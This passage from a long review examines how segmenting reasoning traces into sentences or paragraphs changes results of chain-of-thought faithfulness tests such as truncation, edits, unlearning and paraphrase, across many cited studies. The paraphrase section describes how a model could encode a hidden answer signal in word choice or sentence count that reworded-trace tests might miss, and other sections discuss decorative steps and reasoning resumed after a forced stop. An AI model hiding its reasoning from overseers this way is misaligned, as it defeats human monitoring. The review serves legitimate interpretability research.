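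The ratio of 4.6 is the result most likely to change if the trace is cut by paragraph instead of by sentence. Suppose confidence rises by 0.46 in one sentence and by 0.10 in each of four others, which gives a ratio of 4.6. If the four smaller rises are in one paragraph, that paragraph gains 0.40 and the ratio drops to 1.15. If two of them share a paragraph with the large rise and the other two are in separate paragraphs, the ratio increases to 6.6. Cutting inside sentences could also change the ratio by dividing the large rise between two clauses.

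Another of the paper's observations depends less on step size. Most of gpt-oss-20b's confidence readings were close to either the level with no trace or the level with the full trace. If paragraphs end where sentences end, the paragraph readings are a subset of the sentence readings, so they would mostly be near those two levels too. Confidence that is nearly always low or high must jump somewhere, whatever the step size. We can therefore be fairly sure that the answer forms abruptly, but the claim that it forms "in a single sentence" depends on measuring sentence by sentence.

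The position of the boundary varied between models. Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13–23% of the tokens in its trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Cutting the trace only at paragraph ends would move the boundary to the end of the paragraph that contains it, a delay of less than one paragraph, as long as the same rise remained the largest. The same delay is a larger share of a shorter trace. On MATH-500, one of the mathematics datasets, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 306 tokens when it went straight to its final answer and 688 when it first made a confident guess at a different one. A 40-token paragraph would be 13% of the shorter trace and 6% of the longer one.

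With paragraph cuts, gemma would probably still commit earlier than gpt-oss-20b, though the exact percentages might change. To reverse the order, paragraph cuts would have to delay gemma's boundary by at least 20 percentage points more than gpt-oss-20b's. That would require gemma to write much longer paragraphs, or a different rise to become the largest after sentences were merged. Scalena and colleagues describe sentences as a coarse unit and expect that cutting within them would move the boundary earlier in some traces.

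They also report that in every trace, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its no-trace and full-trace levels at every cut after the boundary. Cutting only between paragraphs would remove some of those cuts, which can't create an exception, so the result should still hold if the boundary doesn't move earlier. Adding cuts within sentences could reveal brief drops in confidence that the cuts between sentences missed.

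Temporary guesses depend on step size in the opposite way. Cutting at paragraphs instead of sentences would record fewer of them in all traces. The traces with a confident guess at another answer were more than twice as long as the others, and Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the extra text to choose between options. But a longer trace has more sentences, and each sentence gives the test another chance to record a guess, as with the any-step scores, so some of the link between length and guessing could come from the number of cut points.

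As a further check, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the harder mathematics set. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model kept its answer in 61%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the second condition also removes all the later sentences, and those might have helped the model recover. Still, moving the boundary a few sentences would be unlikely to produce a gap this wide.

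### Which traces the study left out

These positions apply only to traces in which the reasoning made a clear difference. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. This filter makes sense for locating a jump, because a trace without one has no boundary. It also removes cases in which the model had the answer from the start, so the average boundary falls later than it would over all traces.

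It also means that we can't compare the percentages with the 2023 scores. In the study by Lanham and colleagues, ARC Easy gave the strongest evidence that the model ignored its reasoning. The model got 96% of those questions right without any trace, so the same filter would have removed nearly all of them.

A further filter depends on step size. The method measures confidence from the first token of the answer, so it can't distinguish 49 from 420 if both begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded a trace if such a collision occurred at any cut point. Around 9% of traces had one on average, but for gemma on AIME 2025, the harder mathematics set, 51 of 90 did. Cutting by paragraph would create fewer cut points and therefore fewer traces with collisions, so the study would keep a somewhat different set of traces. A fair comparison of the two step sizes would use only the traces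 that pass the filters at both.

### Scores and thresholds that count steps

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activations, rather than truncation, to find out when the model has settled on an answer. It applies the logit lens, which turns the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. At the end of each step, the researchers checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether the trace had already stated that answer. Their score is the share of steps on which the two checks agree. It averaged 61.9% over nine models and seven benchmarks.

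Their parser cuts traces at newlines, transition words such as "therefore", and the ends of sentences. Its cuts had an F1 score of 0.87 against human annotations of 350 traces, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Like other averages over steps, this score depends on which parts of the trace the parser splits finely. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits internally at step 2, and the trace states the answer at step 8. The checks disagree on steps 2 to 7 and agree on the other four, so the score is 40%. If a different rule joined those six steps into two and left the other four alone, the checks would agree on four of six steps and the score would be 67%. This could easily happen if the middle of the trace were short lines of algebra, which a newline rule separates but a paragraph rule might not. Joining all ten steps in pairs would leave the score at 40%.

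Li and colleagues also sort the disagreements into categories, some of which are defined by a number of steps. In "premature convergence," the model commits internally to an answer at least two steps before the trace states it, which could be two short sentences or most of a page depending on the step size. Suppose the model commits in sentence 4 and the trace states the answer in sentence 8. With one sentence per step, the lead is four steps and the trace qualifies. If the steps are three-sentence paragraphs instead, the commitment falls in the second paragraph and the answer in the third, so the lead is only one step and the trace no longer qualifies.

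The largest category is the "confabulated step", on which the two checks disagree and the probability of the answer changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. If the probability rises by 0.015 in each of four sentences, all four can count as confabulated when each is a separate step, but none do when they form one step, because the change is then 0.06. The threshold is a change in probability, but its effect still depends on how much text each step contains.

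Confabulated steps made up 58.0% of the disagreements that Li and colleagues counted, and premature convergence only 1.4%. Confabulation can recur at every step, whereas premature convergence is a property of the whole trace, so their shares depend on step size. If a trace commits to an answer early and then continues for 12 sentences without changing it, premature convergence is one of 13 events when each sentence is a step, but one of five when the same stretch is divided into four paragraphs.

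Li and colleagues saw a similar difference when they asked three language models to give each trace a single label. The models chose premature convergence in 82% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that one trace that commits early can contain dozens of confabulated steps. But the models also saw the text and a few summary signals instead of the activations, so the gap between 82% and 1.4% doesn't measure the effect of step size alone.

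In one direct test of the parser, Li and colleagues replaced its cuts with human ones. The agreement score moved by less than 0.02 and fewer than 4% of steps changed category, which is good evidence that misplaced cuts did not produce the results. We can learn little from this test about larger steps, because the human segmentation was almost as fine as the parser's. The two step counts were within one of each other in 91.1% of traces.

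### Moving a cut by one or two steps

The same study also truncated traces, and it provides some of the best available evidence on where to cut. Li and colleagues took traces in which only one category was clearly present, cut each at the step that showed that category most strongly, and asked for an answer. They repeated this with cuts one or two steps away and at a random step, then compared how often the answers were correct.

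| Step at which they cut | Traces | Accuracy relative to a cut one or two steps away | Accuracy relative to a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | 2,088 | +2.8 points | +7.8 points |
| Large jump in the answer's probability | 410 | +4.6 points | +16.1 points |
| Confident disagreement with the trace | 38 | −5.3 points | −5.3 points |

The last row has too few traces to support a conclusion. In the first two rows, shifting the cut slightly changes accuracy by a few points, and cutting at a random point changes it more. Li and colleagues conclude that the text after a confabulated step is often unnecessary.

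Part of the advantage may come from the choice of cuts. For confabulated steps, the experiment used the cut where the activations most favoured the correct answer, so a higher rate of correct answers is unsurprising. A random cut can also fall much earlier in the trace, leaving the model with less reasoning to work from. Comparing with neighbouring cuts avoids most of this second problem, so the 2.8-point advantage over them is more informative than the 7.8-point advantage over random cuts.

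The effect also varied by task. Cutting at a confabulated step raised accuracy by 8.0 points over a neighbouring cut on a set of logical deduction puzzles, but made almost no difference on MATH-500 or on graduate-level science questions. A crude segmentation rule will affect results less on a benchmark where many nearby cuts give the same result.

A smaller follow-up gives the clearest evidence that the placement of the cut matters. In 73 traces, Li and colleagues moved the cut from just before a large jump in probability to just after it. Cutting before the jump gave an accuracy 2.7 points lower than a neighbouring cut, a difference that could easily be chance. Cutting after the jump gave an accuracy 13.7 points higher.

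Real segmentation rules can produce the same shift. If the jump comes when the model writes the result of a calculation, the blank-line rule would cut the lamp passage just before the jump, and the full-stop rule would cut it only afterward. However, all the cuts in this experiment came from one parser, so it measures the effect of where the cuts fall at one step size, not the effect of larger steps.

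### Stopping early to save computation

Engineers also truncate traces, to save time and money by stopping a model once more reasoning is unlikely to help. They need a rule for where stopping is allowed, and *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares several. Its system uses a small auxiliary model to predict how confident the main model is, how far its reasoning has progressed and how much remains. When these signals pass set thresholds, the system ends the reasoning at the next permitted point.

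Yang and colleagues tested versions that asked for an early answer at paragraph breaks, at common discourse markers, or only at contrastive markers such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, they found that paragraph breaks gave competitive accuracy and savings. They made paragraph breaks the default because discourse markers differ between models and datasets.

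A faithfulness test is more sensitive to the choice of segmentation rule than an early-exit system is. In an early-exit system, signals determine when the system is ready to stop, and the rule only delays the exit until the next suitable place. If paragraph breaks and markers are both frequent, the two rules will usually produce exits that are close together. A faithfulness test has no such signals and cuts at every step, including points where stopping would be a bad idea.

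Accuracy after an early exit compares the model's answer with the correct one, whereas early answering compares it with the model's own answer after the full trace. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with its full traces and 80 right with shortened ones. It could still have changed its answer on 40 questions, with 20 becoming right and 20 becoming wrong. Lanham and colleagues saw this on LogiQA, where the trace changed many answers, giving the task the second-highest area over the curve, but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

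Matching answers wouldn't settle the question either. On MATH-500, *SpecExit* cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average output from 6,719 to 4,777 tokens, while accuracy went from 96.6% to 96.8%. This suggests that the model didn't need the omitted text, but it doesn't show whether the remaining text was faithful or whether the model had already reached its answer much earlier.

Yang and colleagues ran something close to an early-answering test while preparing their training data. They cut the reasoning off after each paragraph in turn, checked whether the final answer matched the original, and treated everything after the earliest match as redundant. This is the first-match definition of commitment, applied with paragraph-sized steps. Steps that large can delay the match, so the trained system may have learned to stop slightly later than it would have with sentence-sized steps.

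### When the model keeps reasoning

All these experiments assume that the model stops reasoning when someone ends its trace. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that it often does not. Reasoning models normally write a special marker to close their thinking before they answer. When Koh and colleagues inserted the marker partway through a trace, some models kept reasoning where the answer should have been and later wrote a second marker.

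The extra text looked like the reasoning that the cut removed. It was longer when the cut removed more, and it contained words such as "Wait", which almost never appeared after the second marker. Two of the four models tested did this in under 3% of samples, but it was common in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and in QwQ-32B.

The rate depended strongly on how early the cut fell. For the distilled model on MATH-500, it was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and rose to about 40% when the cut removed more than nine tenths. Koh and colleagues never observed a second marker when the model ended its reasoning naturally. So truncation is least reliable near the beginning of a trace, where researchers also look for evidence that the answer was fixed in advance.

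It is less clear whether the kind of cut point matters. One of the two stopping methods in the study ended the reasoning at the word "Wait" once confidence in a trial answer was high enough. The other checked at fixed intervals and stopped when successive answers agreed.

| Model | Reasoning resumed after a stop at "Wait" | Reasoning resumed after a stop at a fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 14 billion parameters | 16.3% | 28.4% |
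| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Fixed intervals did worse for one model and better for the other, so these averages don't show that either kind of cut is generally safer. The two methods also use different criteria for stopping and may stop at different depths. To isolate the effect of the cut point, an experiment would have to compare cuts at "Wait" with cuts at other boundaries, made after the same share of the same trace.

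The additional reasoning can change the answer. Koh and colleagues made the distilled model pay more attention to the inserted marker, which largely stopped it from resuming its reasoning. Among the 99 MATH-500 samples in which it had resumed, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Among the other 401, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the intervention did not make the model worse in general. Some of the apparent success of early exit therefore came from reasoning after the exit.

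*SpecExit*, by Yang and colleagues, reports an extreme case, a baseline that skips the thinking phase altogether. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still wrote an average of 6,395 tokens under this baseline, almost as many as usual, and its accuracy stayed at 96.6%. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model did stop, and its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 55.2%. Qwen had probably just written its reasoning outside the thinking phase, so anyone who looked only at the answers could wrongly conclude that it didn't need the reasoning.

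Faithfulness tests can limit resumed reasoning by leaving the model little or no room to continue after a cut. Lanham and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the next token. Scalena and colleagues begin the final answer for the model and allow at most 64 more tokens. A test that lets the model write freely is more vulnerable, especially if it reports the first cut at which the early answer matches the usual one. If the model resumes its reasoning after a cut near the beginning and reaches its usual answer, the test will record a very early commitment. Resumed reasoning is most likely after early cuts, and sentence cuts allow an earlier first truncation than paragraph cuts do, so finer steps would make this error more common.

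## Experiments that edit the trace: inserted mistakes, removed steps and paraphrases

In an editing experiment, researchers change or remove a single step, whereas truncation removes everything after a cut point. Step size therefore determines how much text each edit affects. Lanham and colleagues edited one sentence at a time in traces that averaged four sentences, so each edit affected about a quarter of the reasoning. The olympiad traces in *TRACES* averaged 469 steps, so editing one step would change about 0.2% of the trace. A model that keeps its answer after such a small edit may still depend heavily on the rest of the trace.

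### A number that appears twice

Suppose a question says that a cinema has 17 rows of 23 seats and has sold 312 tickets, and asks how many seats are free. The model writes two paragraphs:

> Multiplying 17 by 23 gives 391. So the cinema has 391 seats.
>
> The free seats are the total minus the tickets sold.

It then answers 79. Suppose also that this model can do the subtraction without writing it down, but can't multiply 17 by 23 that way.

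| Edit | Seat totals left in the trace | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first sentence | 391 | 79 |
| Remove the second sentence | 391 | 79 |
| Remove the whole first paragraph | None | Wrong |
| Change 391 to 381 in the first sentence and keep the rest | 381 and 391 | 69 or 79 |
| Change 391 to 381 in the first sentence and let the model rewrite the rest | 381, unless the model notices the error | 69 |

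The trace looks irrelevant to the answer if the steps are sentences, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but it looks necessary if the steps are paragraphs, because removing the first one changes the answer.

Smaller steps make the model look less faithful here, because editing a single sentence never flips the answer, while editing the whole paragraph almost always does. The any-step formula predicts the opposite when each step has a fixed chance of flipping the answer.

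In a forum post about their research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish steps that are needed together to reach the answer ("and") from steps where either one is enough ("or"). They point out that editing one step at a time can make an "or" step look unfaithful even though the model uses it.

Larger steps reveal the dependence only if both copies of the number fall in the same step. If the model repeated the 391 ten paragraphs later, removing either paragraph would again change nothing.

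Merging sentences into one step can also hide their effects, because opposite effects could partly cancel. Tutek and colleagues show a four-sentence trace in which making the model forget one sentence raised the probability of its original answer, while forgetting any of the other three lowered it.

### Mistakes in four-sentence traces

Lanham and colleagues generated the mistakes with a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned into an assistant, and limited each mistaken sentence to 30 tokens. They estimate that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible. As in the Huhulian example, the original model then rewrote everything after the mistake.

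The area over the curve was 0.52 for AQuA (algebra problems) and 0.07 for ARC Easy (easy science questions). Every task scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than under truncation. The tasks ranked in the same order, except that HellaSwag and MMLU swapped places.

As with truncation, a different segmentation rule would be unlikely to close the gap between AQuA and ARC Easy, but it could easily change the order of HellaSwag (0.23), MMLU (0.21) and TruthfulQA (0.20), which fall in the middle.

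Part of each score comes from randomness in resampling the rest of the trace, since the model could reach a different answer even from an unaltered first half. A control that regenerates the trace from the same point without inserting an error would measure how often this happens.

Repeating this experiment with paragraphs would change the edits themselves as well as their number. Blank-line steps in *TRACES* averaged between 28 and 46 tokens, so a 30-token limit would cut many of the replacement paragraphs short. The researcher would also have to decide how many errors to put in each paragraph. In the cinema example, changing both totals would be a much stronger edit than changing one, because after a single error ("Multiplying 17 by 23 gives 381. So the cinema has 391 seats") the model could still pick the right total.

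Very small steps cause a different problem because some contain nothing to get wrong. Under the blank-line rule, "The number of lamps in one full trip is:" is part of a step that ends before the result. If a rule made this clause its own step, the error-writing model would have no result to falsify. If many steps are like this, the tested model will keep its answer more often, and its trace will look less important than it is.

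### Keeping or rewriting the rest of the trace

After editing a step, researchers can keep the later steps or let the model write new ones. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to rely more on their written reasoning, compares both options with truncation. The method replaces each step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject area, reworded to match the original's style.

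All three of their scores measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. If *q* is the question, *a* the original answer and *p* the probability the model gives that answer, the scores for step *i* of *n* are:

- **Static faithfulness:** log *p*(*a* | *q*, steps 1 to *n*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, steps 1 to *n* with step *i* replaced)
- **Truncation faithfulness:** log *p*(*a* | *q*, steps 1 to *n*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, steps 1 to *i* − 1)
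- **Regenerated faithfulness:** log *p*(*a* | *q*, steps 1 to *n*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, steps 1 to *i* − 1, the replacement, newly written steps)

A score of 0 means the edit did not change the answer's probability, and a score of 0.69 means the edit halved it. The score for a trace is the average of its steps' scores.

These are the averages for Mistral-7B, a small open model, after ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

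| Score | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Static | 1.10 | 2.05 | 0.03 |
| Truncation | 3.95 | 2.91 | 0.21 |

By the static score, Mistral relied on its steps much more for SVAMP than for GSM8K. By the truncation score, it relied on them more for GSM8K, and the regenerated scores for the two tasks were too close to tell apart. The step size was the same for all three scores. So when two published studies rank tasks differently, the reason could be how they treat the text after an edit, even if they also divide the traces into steps differently.

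Swaroop and colleagues expect regenerated scores to be higher than static ones, because a model that continues from an irrelevant fact can reach a different answer. But regenerating also gives the model a chance to recover from the edit, which might explain why the regenerated score on SVAMP was half the static one.

When an edit leaves the later steps in place, any information they repeat from the edited step stays in the trace. Tutek and colleagues kept the later steps in their version of mistake insertion. In one trace, the model concludes that the rapper Eminem would not do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The edit changes the first sentence to describe him as a talented mathematician but leaves the next two unchanged, where the model wrote that his lyrics are not about mathematics and that rhyming about numbers is different from solving problems. A model could keep its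 answer by relying on those two sentences. If the whole trace were one step, the edit could have changed them too.

Larger steps raise the average truncation score whenever the score falls steadily along the trace. Removing a two-sentence step and everything after it leaves the same text as removing its first sentence and everything after that, so the step gets the same score as its first sentence. Suppose four sentences score 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.5. If we merge them into two pairs, the scores are 4 and 2, for an average of 3. If we treat the whole trace as one step, the score is 4.

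No such rule exists for static scores. If replacing any one of four sentences lowers the log-probability by 0.5 and the effects add up, replacing the sentences in pairs doubles the average drop from 0.5 to 1. If two sentences repeat each other, each can score 0 when replaced alone, while the pair scores well above 0 when replaced together. The score also depends on the replacement text. LIFT inserts a single fact, so replacing a paragraph instead of a sentence would remove more text without inserting more.

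LIFT training raised all three scores for all three models on all three benchmarks. Part of the gain could come from step size if the trained models wrote fewer, longer steps. In the paper's example, the untrained model writes four steps that each score zero, and the trained model writes three that each score about 3. But if the effects of steps are additive, going from four steps to three would raise their average by only a third. On StrategyQA, the regenerated scores rose about fivefold or more, so step size is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

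The same example shows a kind of redundancy that larger steps can't remove. The question is whether playing a type of upbeat rave music at a funeral would be unusual, and its text includes the facts that funerals are sombre and raves are not. The model can find those facts there after an edit of any size. Swaroop and colleagues interpret the four zeros as a sign that the model had already chosen its answer. That is plausible, but the model could also have worked out the answer from the question after the edit.

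### Making the model forget a sentence

Editing the text of a trace leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model can sometimes fill in what the researcher removed. Tutek and colleagues therefore changed the model's parameters. For each sentence of a trace, they trained a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, then asked the copy to answer without any written reasoning. They tested four small models on four sets of questions and scored each trace by the any-step rule.

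The sentence tokenizer often split off the number of a list item, such as "1.", as a separate sentence, which could then have counted as a reasoning step. To prevent this, they wrote a rule by hand that skipped every step with fewer than two content words.

Their results can be used to check the any-step formula's assumption that steps flip the answer independently. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, forgetting a step changed the answer for 19.8% of steps, and traces averaged 7.8 steps. If the assumption held, about 82% of traces would have counted as faithful, but only 39.6% did.

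The flips must therefore cluster in some traces. If the traces are similar in length, about half the steps in a trace with any flips would change the answer. The other three models showed the same pattern on this dataset. If their flips had been independent, 75% to 88% of traces would have been faithful, depending on the model, but only 39% to 64% were.

This makes the trace-level result less sensitive to step size than the formula suggests. If half of a trace's sentences produced a flip before, merging neighbouring sentences would seldom leave the trace with none. Splitting each sentence in half would also add few traces to those counted as faithful, because most of the extra flips would fall in traces that already had some.

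The clustering could also mean that the model is nearly undecided between two options on some questions, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested this with two controls in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. In one, the model forgot an unrelated sentence of similar length from another trace. In the other, it forgot the original sentence with its words shuffled.

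| What LLaMA-3-8B forgot | Traces with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| The original sentences | 36.3% |
| Unrelated sentences | 22.1% |
| The original sentences with shuffled words | 24.7% |

These are averages over the same four datasets. Unlearning unrelated sentences changed about three fifths as many answers as unlearning the real ones, so much of the original score probably reflects the disturbance that unlearning causes. The controls may overcorrect a little, since a model might recover some of a sentence's meaning from its shuffled words.

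Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that the original score and both controls rose with the number of steps in the trace. They suggest that unlearning itself explains much of the rise. The scoring rule could also contribute, because it counts a change in the answer after any of five rounds of unlearning on any step. An eight-step trace therefore has 40 opportunities for the answer to change, though they are not independent. Harder questions might also produce both longer traces and less certain answers.

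Their corrected score is the original share minus the control share, but this subtraction doesn't remove the effect of step size. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of flipping the answer by accident and a 3% chance of flipping it because the content mattered, and that all these events are independent. The difference between the two shares is then 0.17 for 8 steps, 0.25 for 23 steps and 0.05 for 100 steps. It shrinks for long traces because accidents alone flip nearly all of their answers. A study that compares corrected scores would still need traces with similar numbers of steps.

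Unlearning whole paragraphs would probably also disturb the model more. Tutek and colleagues chose the learning rate for each model and dataset so that at least about 95% of the model's answers to other questions stayed the same. A paragraph contains more words to forget, so they might have needed a lower rate to stay within that limit. The model would then have forgotten each word less thoroughly, and comparing sentences with paragraphs would have varied the strength of the edit as well as the step size.

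### Steps below a threshold

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that can detect a step even when earlier text repeats its content. They add small random offsets to the numbers in a step, cut the trace right after it, and measure how much the edit changes the probability of the model's final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes, ignoring their direction:

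True-Thinking Score = ½ (|change with intact earlier steps| + |change with altered earlier steps|)

In the cinema trace, altering "So the cinema has 391 seats" has little effect while the previous sentence still contains 391. If the previous sentence is also wrong, the correct total appears only in this step. Suppose that keeping the step intact then raises the probability of 79 from 0.1 to 0.8. The step's effect is about 0 with the correct context and 0.7 with the wrong one, so its score is the average, 0.35. A test that edited only this step would have scored it near zero.

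Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores at most 0.005. On the competition problems in MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 (around a trillion parameters) and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

These shares could change a lot with larger steps. Decorative steps are mixed in among influential ones, so merging neighbouring steps would often combine the two kinds. If 60% of steps were decorative and scattered at random, only 22% of three-step blocks would be entirely decorative. If 30% were, the figure would be less than 3%. The two models would keep their ranking, but decorative steps would no longer be the majority in either. If the decorative steps came in long runs, the shares would change much less.

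Using smaller steps could raise the shares of decorative steps in two ways. A paragraph that scores 0.012 is above the threshold, but if its effect is spread evenly over three sentences, each scores 0.004 and counts as decorative. Using smaller steps also produces more steps without numbers, which this edit can't change. If those steps stayed in the count with a score of zero, they would count as decorative whether or not the model used them.

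Early steps may also score low because the model has to answer immediately after the edited step, when it may still be far from a solution. If it gives the right answer a probability near zero with or without the edit, the score will be near zero even for a step that the rest of the solution depends on. This could be part of the reason Zhao and colleagues found higher scores for later steps on average.

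Their pruning experiment is stronger evidence that many steps are unnecessary. They removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps all at once and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If many of the low-scoring steps had scored low only because they could substitute for each other, like the two copies of 391, removing them together should have lowered accuracy too. Larger steps would make pruning less precise, because a paragraph with one important sentence would have to be kept or removed as a whole.

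### A horizon measured in steps

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) insert an error into one step, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and delete all the later steps. They then measure how far the correct answer leads the best wrong one in the model's logits (raw output scores), and scale this lead so that they can compare models. Their metric, normalized logit difference decay, is the percentage by which the lead falls. A negative value means that the damaged trace made the model more confident in the correct answer.

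Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic, matching nested brackets (Dyck-n), and logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA). Their "reasoning horizon" is the step, other than the first, at which an error causes the largest average fall. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and conclude that text beyond it contributes little or even does harm.

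Dividing the horizons they list by the number of steps in each task gives a wider range.

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Only three of the nine values fall between 70% and 85%. For two models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so no text comes after it that could be useless. The paper's discussion of GSM8K uses a chain length of six steps instead of eight, which moves a horizon at step 5 from 63% to 83% even though the model hasn't changed.

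Even with a consistent count, these chains are too short for a band as narrow as 70% to 85%. In an eight-step chain, only the sixth step ends in that range. Ye and colleagues report that a second way of finding the horizon agrees to within one step, but one step is 12.5 percentage points of an eight-step chain. If we merged the chain's steps in pairs, horizons at steps 5 and 6 would both become 75%, and the difference between the models would disappear.

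Merging would also enlarge the first step, which the search for a horizon leaves out. In an eight-step chain, merging steps in pairs would raise the excluded share from an eighth to a quarter. The edits would hardly grow, because Ye and colleagues accept an altered step only if its length changes by at most two tokens. A wrong number would therefore make up a smaller share of a paragraph-long step than of a one-sentence step.

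Their result for Gemma on PrOntoQA is less likely to depend on step size. The model answered 99% of the puzzles correctly, but its lead for the right answer grew by an average of 52.5% when the researchers damaged and shortened the trace. The paper gives a value of −22.9 at the horizon. This is by definition the highest average for any step after the first, so the average was negative at all of them. It would still be negative if the researchers used only some of the same cut points and kept the error just before the cut.

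Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design mixes the effect of a damaged step with that of missing later steps, so we can't tell how much of the total effect came from the error. A small effect could mean that the model ignores the damaged step, or that the steps before it were already enough to reach the answer.

None of these editing experiments directly measures the effect of step size. The ablation by Swaroop and colleagues varies how heavily training weights the correct answer, and Tutek and colleagues vary the learning rate. Mitsuhashi and colleagues list using only sentences as a limitation, and Ye and colleagues say that traces without explicit steps would need to be segmented differently. Swaroop and colleagues propose editing several steps together to find redundant ones, which would test much the same thing as using larger steps.

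### Rewording without changing the meaning

The hidden information that paraphrase tests look for could be very simple. For example, a model could write "thus" when it favours option A and "so" when it favours option B.

Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. They did not give the paraphrasing model the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer.

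The paraphrasing experiment did not reword the whole trace, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. If the reworded trace still ends with "the correct answer is (D)", the model will choose D whether or not the earlier wording mattered.

Step size limits how much of the trace this design can test. If only the last sentence of a four-sentence trace states the answer, the longest passage that leaves out the answer covers 75% of the trace with one-sentence steps, but only 50% with two-sentence steps. With a hundred short steps, it could cover 99%, provided the model doesn't mention its answer before the last step. Models often do in long traces, so a researcher would need to find the first mention and stop before it.

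Accuracy after rewording closely matched the original accuracy for almost all tasks and lengths. Lanham and colleagues conclude that the particular wording is unlikely to explain why reasoning improves accuracy. The evidence for this comes mainly from AQuA, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. No other task gained more than 4.4 points, and HellaSwag lost 4.7, so there was little improvement that paraphrasing could have removed. Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change, as happened when the reasoning was truncated on LogiQA.

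The original model could also restore a hidden signal when it wrote the rest of the trace. If the paraphrase covers only the first of six sentences, the model can encode the signal in the other five, for example by choosing between "thus" and "so". Paraphrasing the first five leaves little room for this, so longer paraphrases provide a stronger test. But they also reach later parts of the argument, so a fall in accuracy could come from either the amount of text changed or its position.

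What a paraphrase test can detect depends on whether the paraphrasing model rewords one sentence at a time or a whole passage. Rewording sentences one at a time preserves their number and order, but a model that rewords a whole passage can merge two sentences, move a conclusion to the front or drop a repeated fact.

| Where a signal might be | Sentences reworded separately | Passage reworded as a whole |
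|---|---|---|
| Choice between words such as "so" and "thus" | Usually removed | Usually removed |
| Punctuation inside a sentence | Usually removed | Usually removed |
| Number of sentences before the first calculation | Kept | Possibly removed |
| Order in which the trace introduces facts | Kept | Possibly removed |
| Which facts the trace repeats | Kept | Possibly removed |
| Digits of an intermediate result | Kept | Kept |

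The entries are inferred from what each procedure can change, not measured. Suppose a model writes one sentence before its first calculation when it favours A and two when it favours B. Rewording each sentence separately would preserve this signal, so the test would not detect it. Rewording the whole passage at once could merge the two sentences into one, which would change the signal from B to A.

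A fall in accuracy after rewording a whole passage is harder to interpret, though, because the paraphrase may have lost some of the argument. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, being waves is "the only similarity" between light and sound in the original trace. In the paraphrase, light and sound are similar in being waves but differ in many fundamental ways. The word "only" could matter for a question about what the two have in common. If accuracy fell after a change like this, the loss of ordinary content would be a simpler explanation than a hidden code.

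Rewording one sentence at a time makes such losses easier to find, since a reader can compare each sentence with its original, but it can still cause them. A sentence such as "So it must be the other one" depends on the text around it, and a paraphrasing model given only that sentence could easily misinterpret "the other one". Giving the model the surrounding text while allowing it to change only one sentence would help.

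Redundancy can hide the effect of a paraphrase, just as it can hide the effect of a removal. If the wording of every sentence in a trace encodes the same signal, rewording one sentence leaves the signal in the others, and accuracy will not change. A test that rewords one sentence at a time and restores it before moving on could therefore miss the signal. Rewording each sentence separately and keeping all the changes would remove it without letting the paraphrasing model merge or reorder sentences.

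## Contradiction checks, and the same traces scored at two step sizes

A contradiction check needs only the finished trace from the tested model, so researchers can divide the trace into different steps and repeat the check without running the model again. This makes it the easiest of the four tests to try at a second step size. Two studies have done this, and in one of them faithful outputs went from a majority to a minority.

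### Comparing steps in pairs

The method starts with the self-consistency score of Golovneva and colleagues, which depends on the worst pair of steps in the trace:

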